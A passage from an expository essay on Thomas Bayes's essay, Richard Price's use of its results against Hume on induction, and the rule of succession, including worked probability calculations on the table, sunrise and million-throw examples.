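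The rules for adding and multiplying probabilities follow from the values of such tickets. In Proposition 3, for example, Bayes proves that the probability of two successive events both happening is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if one horse wins today and another wins tomorrow. Today's horse has a 1/4 probability of winning, and if it wins, tomorrow's horse will have a 1/2 probability. The ticket would be worth £50 after a win today, so it is now worth a quarter of that, £12.50. This is 1/8 of £100, so the probability that both horses win is 1/8.

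### Reasoning back from a later event

Proposition 3 goes from an earlier event to a later one, but Bayes's problem requires him to reason from observed results back to something that came before them. Let A be the earlier event and B the later one. In Proposition 5, Bayes considers someone who learns that B has happened and guesses that A happened too. The probability that the guess is right is P(A and B) ÷ P(B), which modern textbooks usually use as the definition of conditional probability. Bayes had to prove it because he had already defined probability by the value of an expectation.

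His proof uses a game that goes on from day to day. On each day A and then B may happen or fail, with the same probabilities every day. The player holds a ticket that pays £100 on the first day when B happens, provided that A has happened that day as well. Let V be the value of the ticket. If A and B both happen on the first day, the ticket pays. If B happens without A, the ticket becomes worthless. If B fails, the player still has the same ticket tomorrow, worth V. So

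V = £100 × P(A and B) + V × (1 − P(B)),

which gives V = £100 × P(A and B) ÷ P(B).

Suppose the player hears that B has happened today but does not yet know about A. Bayes argues that this news leaves the value of the ticket at V. If it lowered the value, the player ought to pay something to return to his earlier position, and to do so again every time he heard the same news, "which is evidently absurd". A similar argument rules out a rise. The ticket now pays £100 if A happened and nothing otherwise, so the probability of A must be V ÷ £100, as the proposition requires.

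Shafer (1982), in *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning*, shows that the argument for Proposition 3 becomes rigorous if we use a tree to represent how events settle step by step, but finds that the argument for Proposition 5 does not stand up to scrutiny. One weakness is that Bayes does not specify how the player learns about B. If the player is sure to hear every day whether B happened or failed, the argument works, because news of a failure would leave the ticket worth V, and news that B happened must therefore do the same. But an informant might mention B only on days when A had happened too, and then hearing of B would make A certain. This gap does not affect Bayes's own application, where the observer hears the result of every trial.

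### The table

In the second part of the essay, Bayes imagines a square table, so level that a ball thrown on it is as likely to stop on one part as on any other of the same size. Someone throws a ball W and draws a line through the point where it stops, parallel to the left-hand side of the table. The same person then throws another ball, O, n times. Bayes says that an event M happens each time O stops to the left of the line and fails each time O stops to the right. An observer who does not know where the line is learns that M has happened p times and failed q times, and has to guess the line's position.

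Let x be the distance of the line from the left-hand side, with the width of the table as 1. Before the observer hears any results, the probability that x lies between two limits is the distance between them, so the probability that it lies between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.2. Once W has stopped, the chance of M on each throw is x. If the line is three-quarters of the way across, for example, the chance of M is 3/4.

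The throw of W thus fixes the chance of M by a process whose probabilities we know. Like the known proportion of biased coins in the mint example, it supplies the prior needed to reverse Bernoulli's theorem. This prior is uniform, meaning it gives equal probability to equal intervals of the unknown chance. It is uniform because of how the table works, and Bayes makes no assumption about ignorance at this stage.

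He then works out the probability that the line lies between two limits and that M also happens p times and fails q times. In modern terms, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Take a narrow strip of the table, of width d, at a distance x from the left. The probability that the line falls in this strip is d.
2. If it does, any particular order of p successes and q failures has probability x^p(1 − x)^q, where the sign ^ marks a power. The p successes and q failures can come in a number of different orders, which Bayes calls E, so the probability of getting them in some order or other is E × x^p(1 − x)^q.
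3. By Proposition 3, the probability that the line falls in the strip and M then happens p times and fails q times is E × x^p(1 − x)^q × d.
4. Adding up the strips between two limits gives the area between those limits under the curve y = E × x^p(1 − x)^q.

Bayes proves the last step, his Proposition 8, in the style of the Greek geometers. He encloses the curve between one set of rectangles that is slightly too large and another that is slightly too small, and shows that any value other than the area under the curve leads to a contradiction.

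In Proposition 9 he applies Proposition 5. The earlier event is that the line lies between limits a and b, and the later one is the record of successes and failures. Dividing the probability of both by the probability of the record gives

P(a < x < b | p successes, q failures) = (area under x^p(1 − x)^q from a to b) ÷ (area under x^p(1 − x)^q from 0 to 1).

The number E cancels because it multiplies both areas. Stigler writes the result in modern notation, with integrals. Statisticians also say that the posterior density of x is proportional to x^p(1 − x)^q, where a density is a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that x lies there. The prior density is flat, so the posterior density takes its shape entirely from the likelihood. It is highest where x equals the observed frequency, and it narrows as the number of trials grows. If M has happened seven times in ten throws,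 the probability that its chance lies between 0.6 and 0.8 is about 0.54, compared with 0.2 before the throws.

### Unbroken success

The areas are easiest to calculate when M has never failed. With q = 0 the curve is y = x^p, and the area under it from 0 to a is a^(p+1) ÷ (p + 1). The whole area, from 0 to 1, is 1 ÷ (p + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

P(x < a | p successes, no failures) = a^(p+1).

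Price works through the simplest case, a single success, in his appendix to Bayes's essay. The curve is then the straight line y = x, and the figure under it is a triangle. A quarter of the triangle's area lies over the left half of the table, so the probability is 1/4 that the chance of M is below one half and 3/4 that it is above. The formula gives the same answer, since (1/2)^2 = 1/4. Each further success halves the probability that the chance is below one half. The odds that M is more likely to happen than to fail are therefore 7 to 1 after two successes, 15 to 1 after three, and 2^(p+1) − 1 to 1 after p successes.

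These odds concern the chance of M and are easily mistaken for odds on the next throw. Price carefully says that after one success there is "an odds of three to one for somewhat more than an even chance" of another. The probability that M will happen on the next throw is 2/3, not 3/4. This is the average of the possible values of x, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

Price then supposes that an event has happened ten times without failing, and asks how probable it is that its chance lies between 2/3 and 16/17. The answer is

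(16/17)^11 − (2/3)^11,

or about 0.50. (Price printed .5013, and the exact figure is .5018.) Nearly all the remaining probability, about 0.49, is that the chance is higher than 16/17, and only about 0.01 is that it is lower than 2/3. Ten successes in a row therefore make it almost certain that the event happens more often than it fails, but they leave a great deal of doubt about whether it fails once in ten trials or once in a hundred.

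A single failure changes the calculation only slightly. Price imagines someone who knows nothing about a lottery except that the first eleven draws have produced ten blanks and one prize. The probability that there are between nine and eleven blanks to each prize, as this person might guess, is only about 0.08, while the probability that there are fewer than nine is about 0.66. The posterior curve peaks at ten to one, but it falls gradually toward lower ratios, so most of the area lies on that side.

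When successes and failures are both numerous, the exact formula has too many terms to work out by hand. For such cases, Bayes devised two further rules that give limits between which the answer must lie.

### From the table to any unknown event

The theorem so far covers only the table, where a thrown ball fixes the chance of the event, but nobody threw a ball to fix the chance that the lamp on the unfamiliar machine will light. In a Scholium, or explanatory comment, after Proposition 9, Bayes argues that the same rule applies to any "unknown event", by which he means one "concerning the probability of which we absolutely know nothing" before the trials begin.

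Bayes starts from the number of successes. In n trials, an event can happen any number of times from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 possibilities. Bayes says that if the event is unknown, he has no reason to expect any one of these numbers more than another, so he gives each a probability of 1/(n + 1). This is an early use of what philosophers later called the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. Bayes could have applied this rule directly to the chance, treating all its possible values as equally probable because we know nothing about it.

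The event M on the table has this property. Bayes proves it with calculus, but it can be shown more simply. The throw of W and the n throws of O are all made in the same way, so W's resting place is equally likely to be first from the left, second, or in any other position among the n + 1 resting places. The number of successes is the number of O's resting places to the left of W, so every number from 0 to n is equally probable. Bayes concludes that we may reason about an unknown event as if something like the throw of W had fixed its chance.

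Bayes judged each number of successes equally probable, which does not make each sequence of results equally probable. Two trials can produce two successes, a success then a failure, a failure then a success, or two failures. If each of these sequences had probability 1/4, a success on the first trial would leave the probability of success on the second at 1/2, and nobody could learn from experience. On Bayes's judgement, zero, one and two successes each have probability 1/3, and the two sequences with one success have probability 1/6 each. A success on the first trial then raises the probability of success on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

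The equal division between the mixed sequences depends on exchangeability, the judgement that the order of successes and failures does not affect a sequence's probability. Bayes secures this by defining repeated trials as independent events "exactly similar to each other". Zabell (1989) notes in *The Rule of Succession* that, under exchangeability, the probability of each number of successes determines the probability of every sequence with that number. In four trials, for example, exactly three successes have probability 1/5 and can come in four orders, so each order has probability 1/20.

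For two trials, the uniform prior is not the only one that makes 0, 1 and 2 successes equally probable, so Bayes has not merely restated that prior in other words. Suppose a box holds six coins: one with heads on both sides, one with tails on both sides and four fair ones. Someone takes a coin at random and tosses it twice. The probability of two heads is 1/6 + (4/6 × 1/4), which is 1/3. The probability of two tails is the same, so the probability of one head and one tail is also 1/3. But the prior for the coin's chance of heads is not uniform, because that chance can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

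The two priors also give different answers to Bayes's question. After one head, the coin's chance of heads exceeds one half only if it is the two-headed coin, which has probability 1/3. On the table, after one success, the probability that the chance of success exceeds one half is 3/4. So judging only that 0, 1 and 2 successes are equally probable is not enough to determine how probable it is that the chance exceeds one half.

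The coins still match the table for three tosses, where each number of heads has probability 1/4, but not for four. With four tosses, the probability of exactly two heads is 1/4 and that of exactly one head is 1/6, whereas on the table every number of successes has probability 1/5. Only the uniform prior makes every number of successes equally probable however many trials there are.

Bernoulli's theorem helps to explain why. In a million trials, the frequency of success will almost certainly be very close to the chance. If every number of successes from 0 to a million is equally probable, the frequency has a probability of about 1/10 of being below 0.1, about 1/10 of being between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The chance must then have almost the same probability of lying in each interval, and any difference shrinks towards zero with more trials, so equal intervals of the chance must have equal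 probability.

It can also be proved exactly that Bayes's judgement requires a uniform prior. The probability of n successes in n trials is the average value of x^n under the prior, where x is the unknown chance of success. Bayes's judgement requires this average to be 1/2 for one trial, 1/3 for two, 1/4 for three, and so on without end. The uniform distribution has these averages, and by a later theorem no other distribution between 0 and 1 has all of them.

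Bayes supplied neither proof. He showed that the table makes every number of successes equally probable, but he needed the converse, that an event for which every number of successes is equally probable must follow the rule for M. The inference is valid if his phrase "in a certain number of trials" means any number of trials, but it fails if the phrase means one particular number, as the coins show. The first reading is more natural, because his propositions hold for every p and q.

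This argument has an advantage over simply declaring the chance uniform, because people can count successes but cannot observe a chance. Zabell points out that a version of the calculation with a finite urn replaces the unknown chance with the proportion of successes in the whole collection. Even so, Bayes starts from a judgement about what to expect when we know nothing, and the rules of probability do not require that judgement. The biographical entry *Bayes, Thomas* describes the Scholium as an argument by analogy that does not follow from any standard axioms. Many later objections to the uniform prior concern this step.

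### Bayes's hesitation

Bayes first planned a more direct solution. Price reports that Bayes at first thought the prior for any unknown event must be uniform, and that the rest would then be easy to calculate by the usual methods. Price found a "very ingenious solution" of this kind among Bayes's papers.

Bayes later reflected that some people might not find the postulate reasonable. According to Price, he therefore proved his result in another form and gave his reasons for applying it more widely in a Scholium, outside the proofs, to keep "any thing that might admit dispute" out of his mathematical reasoning. This is why the essay uses a table: Bayes had once meant to postulate a uniform prior for all unknown events, but in the proofs it is a fact about this particular apparatus.

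It is less clear how far Bayes himself doubted the claim. Zabell reads Price as saying that Bayes came to doubt the postulate's validity, and mentions that some later commentators, including the statistician R. A. Fisher, thought such doubts had kept Bayes from publishing. Bayes did keep at least some of his results to himself for more than a decade. But Price mentions only a worry about what other people would accept, and Bayes may have had other reasons for delay, such as his unsatisfactory rules for large numbers.

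In the Scholium, Bayes argues that the rule for M is the proper one for an unknown event. He treats our lack of any reason to expect one number of successes over another as sufficient grounds for the rule, and says that from then on he will "take for granted" that it holds for any event about whose probability nothing is known. Proposition 10 then applies it to unknown events without mentioning a table. Some of his wording is more cautious. He writes that the rule "seems to appear" to be the proper one, and that he may reason "as if" the event's chance had been settled in a suitable way. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) treats this wording as a warning that the result applies only if the mechanism behind an event justifies a uniform prior, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the passage. A reader who rejects the Scholium can still accept everything up to Proposition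 9, but must then find another prior for the lamp.

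## How did Price use Bayes's result to defend induction?

Price applied Bayes's rule for unknown events to nature. He asked how strongly a run of uniform cases, such as wood burning, stones falling or the sun rising, supports expecting another. He did this first in his appendix to Bayes's essay and later, openly against Hume, in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767).

### The solid and the sun

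In the appendix, Price imagines someone throwing a die-like solid without knowing how it is made or how many sides it has. Before the first throw, it is extremely improbable that any particular side named in advance will come up, because infinitely many sides are equally possible. Some side must come up, and the first throw shows us only that the solid has that side. Price holds that this gives us no reason to think the side common or rare. We can now ask about the chance of that side on later throws, but we know only that this chance lies between 0 and 1.

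That is the ignorance Bayes's problem requires, so Price starts calculating at the second throw. If the first result is repeated once, the rule for unbroken success gives odds of 3 to 1 that the solid has more sides of that sort than of all others together. After p repetitions, the odds are (2^(p+1) − 1) to 1.

As Stigler points out, Price excluded one observation because it had suggested the hypothesis he was testing. Stigler contrasts this with the logician William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1877 that if someone sees one shark accompanied by a pilot fish, the odds are 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. John Venn, another logician, objected that a single sighting does not settle what would count as a repetition, such as whether the pilot fish must swim in front, at the same distance, or in the same ocean and season. Price's method raises the same question. Anyone can tell whether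 a marked side has come up again, but a natural event can be described in many ways, and observing it once does not show which description is right.

The first throw also does not by itself justify odds of 3 to 1, after the second, that the side is more common than all the others. Someone who took seriously the idea of infinitely many sides might well suspect that the side thrown was one of a great many. Suppose that after the first throw this person's probabilities for the side's chance x followed the curve (1 − x)^9 instead of a flat line, so that x averaged 1/11. If the second throw gave the same side, the odds would still be about 170 to 1 against its being more common than all the others. Price therefore needs Bayes's argument for the flat line as well as the story of the solid.

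Price says that his observations about the solid apply strictly to nature. Before any experience, nobody could have guessed that wood would burn in a fire or that an unsupported stone would fall, and a first experiment would not suggest that nature is uniform. Hume would agree, but Price's calculation answers Hume's question of how a hundred similar instances can support a conclusion that one does not. Each repetition is more probable if the event's chance is high than if it is low, so each one raises the probability that the chance is high, even if the instances are all alike.

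Price's main example is a person "just brought forth into this world", who must work out from observation alone how it behaves. He notices the sun first, and when it sets he has no idea whether he will see it again. After it returns once, the odds are 3 to 1 that another return is more likely than not, and these odds increase with each return. Price adds that no finite number of returns could make him certain.

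### A million returns

Price then supposes that the solid has shown the same side a million times in a row. The first throw does not count, so there are 999,999 successes. By the rule for unbroken success, the probability that the chance is below a is a^1,000,000. Odds of 1,600,000 to 1 in favour of the side correspond to a chance of 1,600,000/1,600,001, and

(1,600,000/1,600,001)^1,000,000 = 0.5353.

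The probability that the odds exceed 1,600,000 to 1 is therefore 0.4647. A similar calculation gives a probability of 0.4895 that they are below 1,400,000 to 1. Both probabilities are less than one half, so the median, which the true odds are equally likely to be above or below, lies between the two odds, at about 1,443,000 to 1.

Price warns that this does not make the true odds likely to lie between 1,400,000 and 1,600,000 to 1, a range with a probability of only about 0.05. He has to widen the range to between 600,000 and 3,000,000 to 1 before it is more likely than not to contain them, with a probability of 0.527. Stigler checked these results and found them correct, but he found a slip in Price's further claim that the odds are more likely to lie between 900,000 and 1,900,000 to 1 than in any other range with the same ratio between its limits. That range has a probability of about 0.262,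 while the range from roughly 704,000 to 1,487,000 to 1 has a probability of about 0.269.

The same figures hold for someone who has seen the sun return a million times, which would take over 2,700 years. Price gives this observer odds of 2^1,000,000 to 1 that another return is more likely than not. The number 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits. (Strictly, the odds are almost twice as large, because here he counts a million returns after the first appearance.) So the observer can be practically certain that the sun is more likely to return than not, and still have little idea whether to expect a failure once in 600,000 days or once in three million.

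For a long unbroken run, the middle value is about 1.44 times the number of successes. A run ten times as long supports odds only about ten times as high, so the support for another success keeps growing but is limited by the length of the record. Taking the observed frequency as the chance would give certainty after a single success. Price says that people who judge this way will be "greatly deceived" when successes or failures are few. He recommends Bayes's solution especially for such cases, where De Moivre's methods offer little help.

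### Ignorance and background knowledge

Price says in the appendix that these results "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". People who have watched the world for a while have found that it is generally regular and that its laws are stable, so one or a few experiments can reasonably give them a much stronger expectation than the figures allow for the newcomer. Price compares this to finding an object in a place where we know people usually store things of one kind together, and expecting to find many more like it. He insists that this does not contradict his deductions but is a particular case to which they apply.

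This is sensible, but Price does not carry out the calculation. Bayes's rule deals with one kind of event at a time, so the regularity of fire and falling stones cannot affect the prior for the sun. Price would have needed a prior covering many kinds of event together, so that finding some of them regular made it more probable that the others were too. Without one, he can calculate how strongly someone who has seen nothing but sunrises should expect another tomorrow, but not how strongly an ordinary person should.

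The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that even the newcomer can justify a precise probability. He argues that precise probabilities are legitimate only where the facts are precise enough to support them, and that otherwise they may be products of an unsuitable method. He traces this problem to the earliest Bayesian analyses, including the sunrise calculations. Price's probability, given to four decimal places, is vulnerable to this objection because the newcomer knows of nothing that corresponds to a level table and a ball thrown at random. The objection is weaker against the rougher claim that repeated success is a reason to expect more, since many other priors also support it.

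### From steady ratios to steady causes

Price used his lottery to deal with mixed experience. After ten blanks and one prize, a listener who guesses that there are between nine and eleven blanks to each prize has a probability of only about 0.08 of being right. If the draws continue in the same ratio, the probability rises to 0.11 after 20 blanks and two prizes, 0.15 after 40 and four, and 0.25 after 100 and ten. Price noted that most people would probably have expected higher figures, and took this as a warning against judging such matters without calculation.

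For 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes, the exact rule was too laborious. Using Bayes's approximation, Price put the probability between 0.7953 and 0.9405, but the correct figure is about 0.71. In the dissertation, written after he had improved the approximation, he correctly gives odds of a little more than 2 to 1. For 10,000 blanks and 1,000 prizes, he says only that the probability is greater than 0.97421. It is about 0.999.

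As the draws accumulate, the listener can become practically certain that the wheel (the drum that holds the tickets) contains about ten blanks to each prize. Price concludes more generally that after a great many experiments on any kind of event, people may infer that the causes of its happening and the causes of its failing are in the observed ratio. He adds that if an event whose causes they thought they knew departs from the expected ratio, they have reason to suspect unknown causes. In a footnote to the dissertation, he says the calculations demonstrate that the order of nature comes from "permanent causes established by an intelligent Being", not from chance.

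The calculation does not demonstrate this. Price assumes that the contents of the wheel stay the same and asks only what they are. On that assumption, a long record can single out one fixed ratio from all the others, but he never compares a fixed ratio with a changing one or with no ratio at all. Inferring an intelligent designer is a further step, and nothing in Bayes's essay supports it. The lottery better supports the smaller claim that observation can reveal how strong a stable cause is, if there is one.

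### The wheel of papers

In the dissertation, Price argues against Hume without mathematics in the main text. Suppose he draws a paper from a wheel that he knows to contain more white papers than black. He sees intuitively that white is more probable, so he expects it. Suppose instead that he does not know what is in the wheel, but has drawn a white paper a hundred times in a row. He sees that the wheel probably contains more white papers than black, and again he expects white. Price finds neither case more difficult than the other, and thinks it absurd in both "to ascribe the expectation, not to knowledge, but to instinct". He says that when we do not know the causes at work, our assurance of the laws of nature is exactly the same.

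In Price's view, Hume had represented this expectation as a great mystery and then explained it as mere habit. Price replied that "never before were such difficulties raised on a point so plain". In the first edition he added that anyone who made a mystery of it would deserve to be laughed at rather than argued with. He met Hume soon after the book came out, and Stigler records that he softened such remarks for the second edition of 1768, where he wrote only that such a person does not deserve serious argument. Hume thanked Price for his civility in a letter of March 1767. He called the light in which Price had put the controversy "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", but wanted more time to judge it. Hume does not seem to have changed his position.

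The two draws are less alike than Price suggests. When he knows what is in the wheel, he reasons from the contents to the draw. Hume had denied that even this gives a reason for belief, but his argument was weak, and Price can fairly say that more white papers are a reason to expect white. When he doesn't know what is in the wheel, he must first reason from the draws to the contents, and for this he needs a prior. If he puts each paper back and uses Bayes's uniform prior, the odds that white papers outnumber black are 2^101 − 1 to 1. But someone who was certain from the start that the numbers were equal would attribute the hundred white papers to luck and still give black an even chance. Price's conclusion is reasonable for anyone without that conviction, but it is not self-evident in the way that he finds it self-evident that more white papers make white more likely.

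Price can answer Hume's point that infants and animals learn from experience without following intricate arguments. If people perceive intuitively that repetition is a reason for expectation, they need calculation only to find out how strong the expectation should be. For animals, Price could appeal to instinct, which he elsewhere calls a lower and less perfect substitute for knowledge. He would find it harder to explain why a child who avoids candles has knowledge when a dog that does the same has only instinct.

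### Does constant recurrence need a cause?

Price's argument about the wheel rests on a principle about causes. He says people expect an experiment that has often succeeded to succeed again because they perceive intuitively that such constancy "must proceed from something in the constitution of natural causes". In his view, anyone who denies this must show either that it is not a first principle of reason that everything that happens has a cause, or that constant recurrence does not need one.

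Price defends the principle at greater length in his main philosophical work, *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals*, first published in 1758. He agrees with Hume that the senses show us only one event following another, never one event producing another. But Hume traced the idea of a necessary connection to habit, while Price concludes that it must come from the understanding. In his view, the understanding not only sorts what the senses deliver but also perceives necessary truths directly, including the truth that every change has a cause. This is a rationalist theory of knowledge, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price*, Price owed his main doctrines largely to the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth.

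A footnote in the *Review* connects the principle with induction. If a die keeps landing on six, we become more confident that it will do so again. It becomes increasingly evident to us that every side is a six, that the thrower has some special skill, or that something in the die makes it land that way.

Hume had already attacked the causal maxim, that whatever begins to exist has a cause, in the section of the *Treatise* headed "Why a cause is always necessary" (1.3.3). He argues first that the maxim is not intuitively certain. Intuition, he says, discovers only relations that depend entirely on the ideas compared, namely resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions in quantity or number, and the maxim states none of these. He then argues, as he does about the uniformity principle, that nobody can demonstrate the maxim, because denying it involves no contradiction. The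 idea of a cause is distinct from the idea of a beginning of existence, so we can conceive of an object as non-existent at one moment and existent the next without adding the idea of a cause.

Saying that every effect must have a cause does not help either. That is true because "effect" means something with a cause, but it does not show that every event has a cause, just as the fact that every husband must have a wife does not show that every man is married. Hume did not think that events happen without causes, but he thought that our confidence in the maxim that every event has a cause comes from experience. If he is right, Price cannot use the maxim to justify learning from experience without circular reasoning.

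Price could concede the point about demonstration. In the *Review* he suggests that people who deny that reason assures us of causes really mean that nobody can deduce the principle. He agrees that nobody can, because there is nothing plainer to deduce it from. On intuition, he would reject Hume's list of relations, because he thinks the understanding also perceives, for example, that two particles of matter cannot occupy the same place at once, which no number of experiments could establish.

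He could also resist the argument from conceivability. Thinking of a thing's beginning without thinking of a cause is different from conceiving that it has no cause, just as thinking of a triangle without considering its angles is different from conceiving of a triangle whose angles do not add up to two right angles. Even if the idea of an uncaused beginning contains no contradiction, this shows only that such a beginning is possible in a weak sense. *Hume, the Causal Principle, and Kemp Smith* explains that a proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with itself, but that there are stronger kinds of possibility. A rationalist can hold that some consistent descriptions could never be true.

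If a critic admits that the principle seems self-evident but attributes this to some faculty other than the understanding, Price asks why the critic does not say the same of every self-evident truth. This is a good challenge, but Hume can reply that denying the causal maxim, unlike denying a truth of arithmetic, does not lead to contradiction. Price admits that he can only appeal to common sense against someone who denies the maxim. His position is coherent, but it gives a follower of Hume little reason to change sides.

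A second difficulty is that even if the maxim is true and every event has a cause, a series of similar events need not have a common one. A later chapter of Price's own *Review* contains a counterexample. Price describes a die with a million faces and asks whether a person without special skill could throw the same chosen face a million times running. He says people would call this impossible, but if throwing that face is physically possible the first time, it is possible the second time and every time after that. The movement of the hand would cause each throw, yet nothing in the die would favour the chosen face. So constant recurrence does not strictly require a standing cause. Coincidence is only a very bad explanation of it, and this is a judgement of probability, which Bayes's theorem can support better than a maxim about causes can.

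Hume would also ask why the cause should continue to operate as it has. A die marked with a six on every side keeps turning up sixes only if the marks stay where they are. In the footnote on the die, Price further assumes that the cause of a constant result must operate regularly in given circumstances. Hume raises this issue at the end of the section on the maxim, where he asks why we conclude that particular causes must have particular effects. Price's first principle does not answer that question, even if reason perceives the principle.

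### Expectation without certainty

Price makes two claims about uniform experience. The first is that uniform experience makes it reasonable to expect another case, in proportion to the number and constancy of past cases. He directs this claim against Hume's appeal to custom. In the footnote that reports his calculations, he answers that the understanding can determine in every case what we should conclude from experience and "what precise degree of confidence" to place in the conclusion.

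His second claim, which he needs for his reply on miracles, is that this confidence never becomes certainty, however long the run. If the tide has come in on time a million times, the odds that it will come in on time again are probably well over a million to one, but there may be "secret causes in the frame of things" that will one day prevent it.

The million-faced die helps explain why there is always a gap. Price introduced it in a discussion of God's goodness, to distinguish what is extremely improbable from what is physically impossible. Throwing a chosen face on such a die is improbable, but throwing a six with a die that has no six on it is impossible. Improbability can increase without limit, whereas impossibility has no degrees. If the solid that has shown the same side a million times has no other side, it cannot show a different one on the next throw. If it has one different side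 in 1,600,000, a different result is only very improbable. A million identical throws are compatible with both suppositions, so nobody can tell from the throws alone which is true.

Price goes further than denying certainty. He says there is not "the least probability" that the solid would never turn another side, and the greatest probability that it would. Part of his reason is that small risks add up. One more repetition may be almost certain, but two more are less probable than one, and three less than two. He concludes that the probability of continued repetition eventually falls below an even chance. He thinks the solid would probably turn a different side within the next 1,600,000 throws. On Bayes's assumptions, the probability that it would is about 0.62.

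His other reason is that infinitely many proportions of sides would account for the result of the million throws. For example, a solid with 1,600,000 sides of one sort to one of another would probably show the common sort every time, so Price thinks that it would "completely account" for the result. The supposition that all the sides are of one sort is only one of these possibilities, so he judges it extremely improbable.

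But a solid with no other sides was certain to produce this result, while one with the proportion of 1,600,000 to one had a probability of about 0.54 of doing so. The million throws therefore favour the supposition of no other sides, though by less than 2 to 1. The great improbability Price describes comes from how he distributed probability before the first repetition, when he gave no special weight to the possibility that the solid had only one kind of side.

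## Can observed regularity make an exceptionless law probable?

Price held that if a solid turns up the same side in a million throws, we have strong reason to expect that side on the next throw, but that another side will almost certainly turn up some day. Both claims follow from Bayes's uniform prior. On that prior, a long run of successes makes the next success very probable, but the law that the event never fails still has probability zero.

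### The rule of succession

Price calculated the probability that an event's chance is above one half. Someone who has watched the sun rise many times is more likely to ask for the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Neither Bayes nor Price derived the general answer, as Earman notes, but it follows quickly from Bayes's table.

Suppose that the ball O has stopped to the left of the line on each of n throws. The ball W, which fixed the line, then lies furthest to the right of n + 1 balls. The next throw fails only if O stops to the right of W, and so to the right of every earlier ball. Since all the throws are alike, the new ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, and the probability that it takes the one furthest right is 1/(n + 2). Therefore

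P(next success | n successes, no failures) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The areas under Bayes's curves give the same result. With a uniform prior, the probability of n successes in n trials is the area under x^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2), and dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2). If only s of the n trials succeed, the same method gives Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2).

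The rule gives far lower odds than Price's calculation. After ten successes, the odds are 11 to 1 that the next trial will succeed, but 2,047 to 1 that the chance of success is above one half. After a million successes, the odds of another success are still only about a million to one. Anyone who took Price's larger number as the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow would be far too confident.

According to Howson's *A Logic of Induction* (1997), the rule impressed people in the late eighteenth century because it seemed to refute Hume. It let them calculate the probability of future events from past ones, and it appeared to assume only an evenly distributed ignorance. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He put the beginning of recorded history five thousand years back, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds on the sun's rising tomorrow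 were 1,826,214 to 1.

Later writers ridiculed this figure, usually without quoting the next sentence, which Zabell restores. In it, Laplace says that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who knows the principle that regulates days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. The bet therefore represents only what can be learned from repetition alone, as Price's figures do for his newcomer to the world. The English logician Augustus De Morgan made the same point in 1847, describing the rule's probabilities as "merely minima" that other knowledge might raise.

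Other knowledge can also lower these probabilities. The rule of succession applies only to trials with the same unknown chance, so it doesn't apply to surviving another year, since everyone knows that the risk of dying changes with age. This answers an old objection, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) repeat in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, that the rule gives a ten-year-old child a probability of 11/12 of living another year and a man of eighty 81/82.

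Before any trials, when n is 0, the rule gives a success a probability of 1/2. The economist John Maynard Keynes objected in 1921 that this contradicts the rule's derivation, which starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* reports. But those values are possible chances of success, and 1/2 is their average. If a mint's coins had chances of heads spread evenly from 0 to 1, someone who tossed a coin taken at random should give heads a probability of 1/2, even though hardly any of the coins would be fair.

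### From the next case to every case

A law says more than that the next trial will succeed. To find the probability that the next r trials all succeed, divide the probability of n + r successes in a row, 1/(n + r + 1), by the probability of the n already observed:

P(next r all succeed | n successes, no failures) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + r + 1).

Given Laplace's record of sunrises, the probability that the sun will rise every day for another century is 0.98, for another 5,000 years about one half, and for another 45,000 years about one tenth. After a million successes, the probability of a further million without a failure is just over one half. The probability falls towards zero as the number of further cases grows without limit. So if a law covers infinitely many cases, no finite record of successes gives it a probability above zero on Bayes's prior.

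The uniform prior gives an exceptionless law a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Such a law requires the event to have a chance of exactly 1. On this prior, the probability that the chance lies in an interval is the interval's width, and a single value has no width. The law is still possible, because the chance must have some value and every other exact value, such as 0.7, also starts with a probability of zero.

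A slightly weaker claim can be highly probable. After a million successes, the probability that the chance of success is above 0.99999 is about 0.99995. An observer of a million black ravens can thus be nearly certain that fewer than one raven in 100,000 is some other colour, but must still give zero probability to all ravens being black. Rathmanner and Hutter find this unacceptable, because it amounts to being certain in advance that every generalisation has exceptions. Earman calls the combination a "curious blend of inductivism and anti-inductivism". He adds, with some amusement, that it makes miracles in Hume's sense certain to exist, since any observed regularity is sure to have an exception somewhere in an infinite series. It does not follow that any particular report of an exception is true.

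Price never wrote down the formula for r trials, but he accepted its consequence for nature as well as for the solid. He also wanted that consequence, because a calculation that made exceptionless laws probable would have helped Hume. When he defends miracles in the dissertation, which Earman reprints, Price argues that uniform experience gives us no reason to conclude that the course of nature will never be interrupted, and that there must always be reason against that conclusion.

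He then goes too far by suggesting that miracles are less improbable than comets, magnetism and electricity were before anyone had observed them. His reason is that the course of nature is far more likely to fail at some time than to contain any particular power we could guess beforehand. But he is comparing a failure of any kind, at any time, with one specific power. A specific miracle, such as the calming of a storm by a man's word, is as hard to guess beforehand as magnetism, and the zero probability of exceptionless laws does not make it likely.

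### Broad's bag and Carnap's descriptions

Since nobody will ever meet infinitely many ravens, it is natural to suspect that the trouble comes only from the infinite. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability*, showed that a finite number of cases hardly helps. The English philosopher C. D. Broad considered a bag of N counters in which every number of white counters from 0 to N is equally probable. Someone draws n counters at random without putting any back, and all of them are white. The probability that the next is white is again (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the bag. The probability that every counter in the bag is white is

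(n + 1) ÷ (N + 1).

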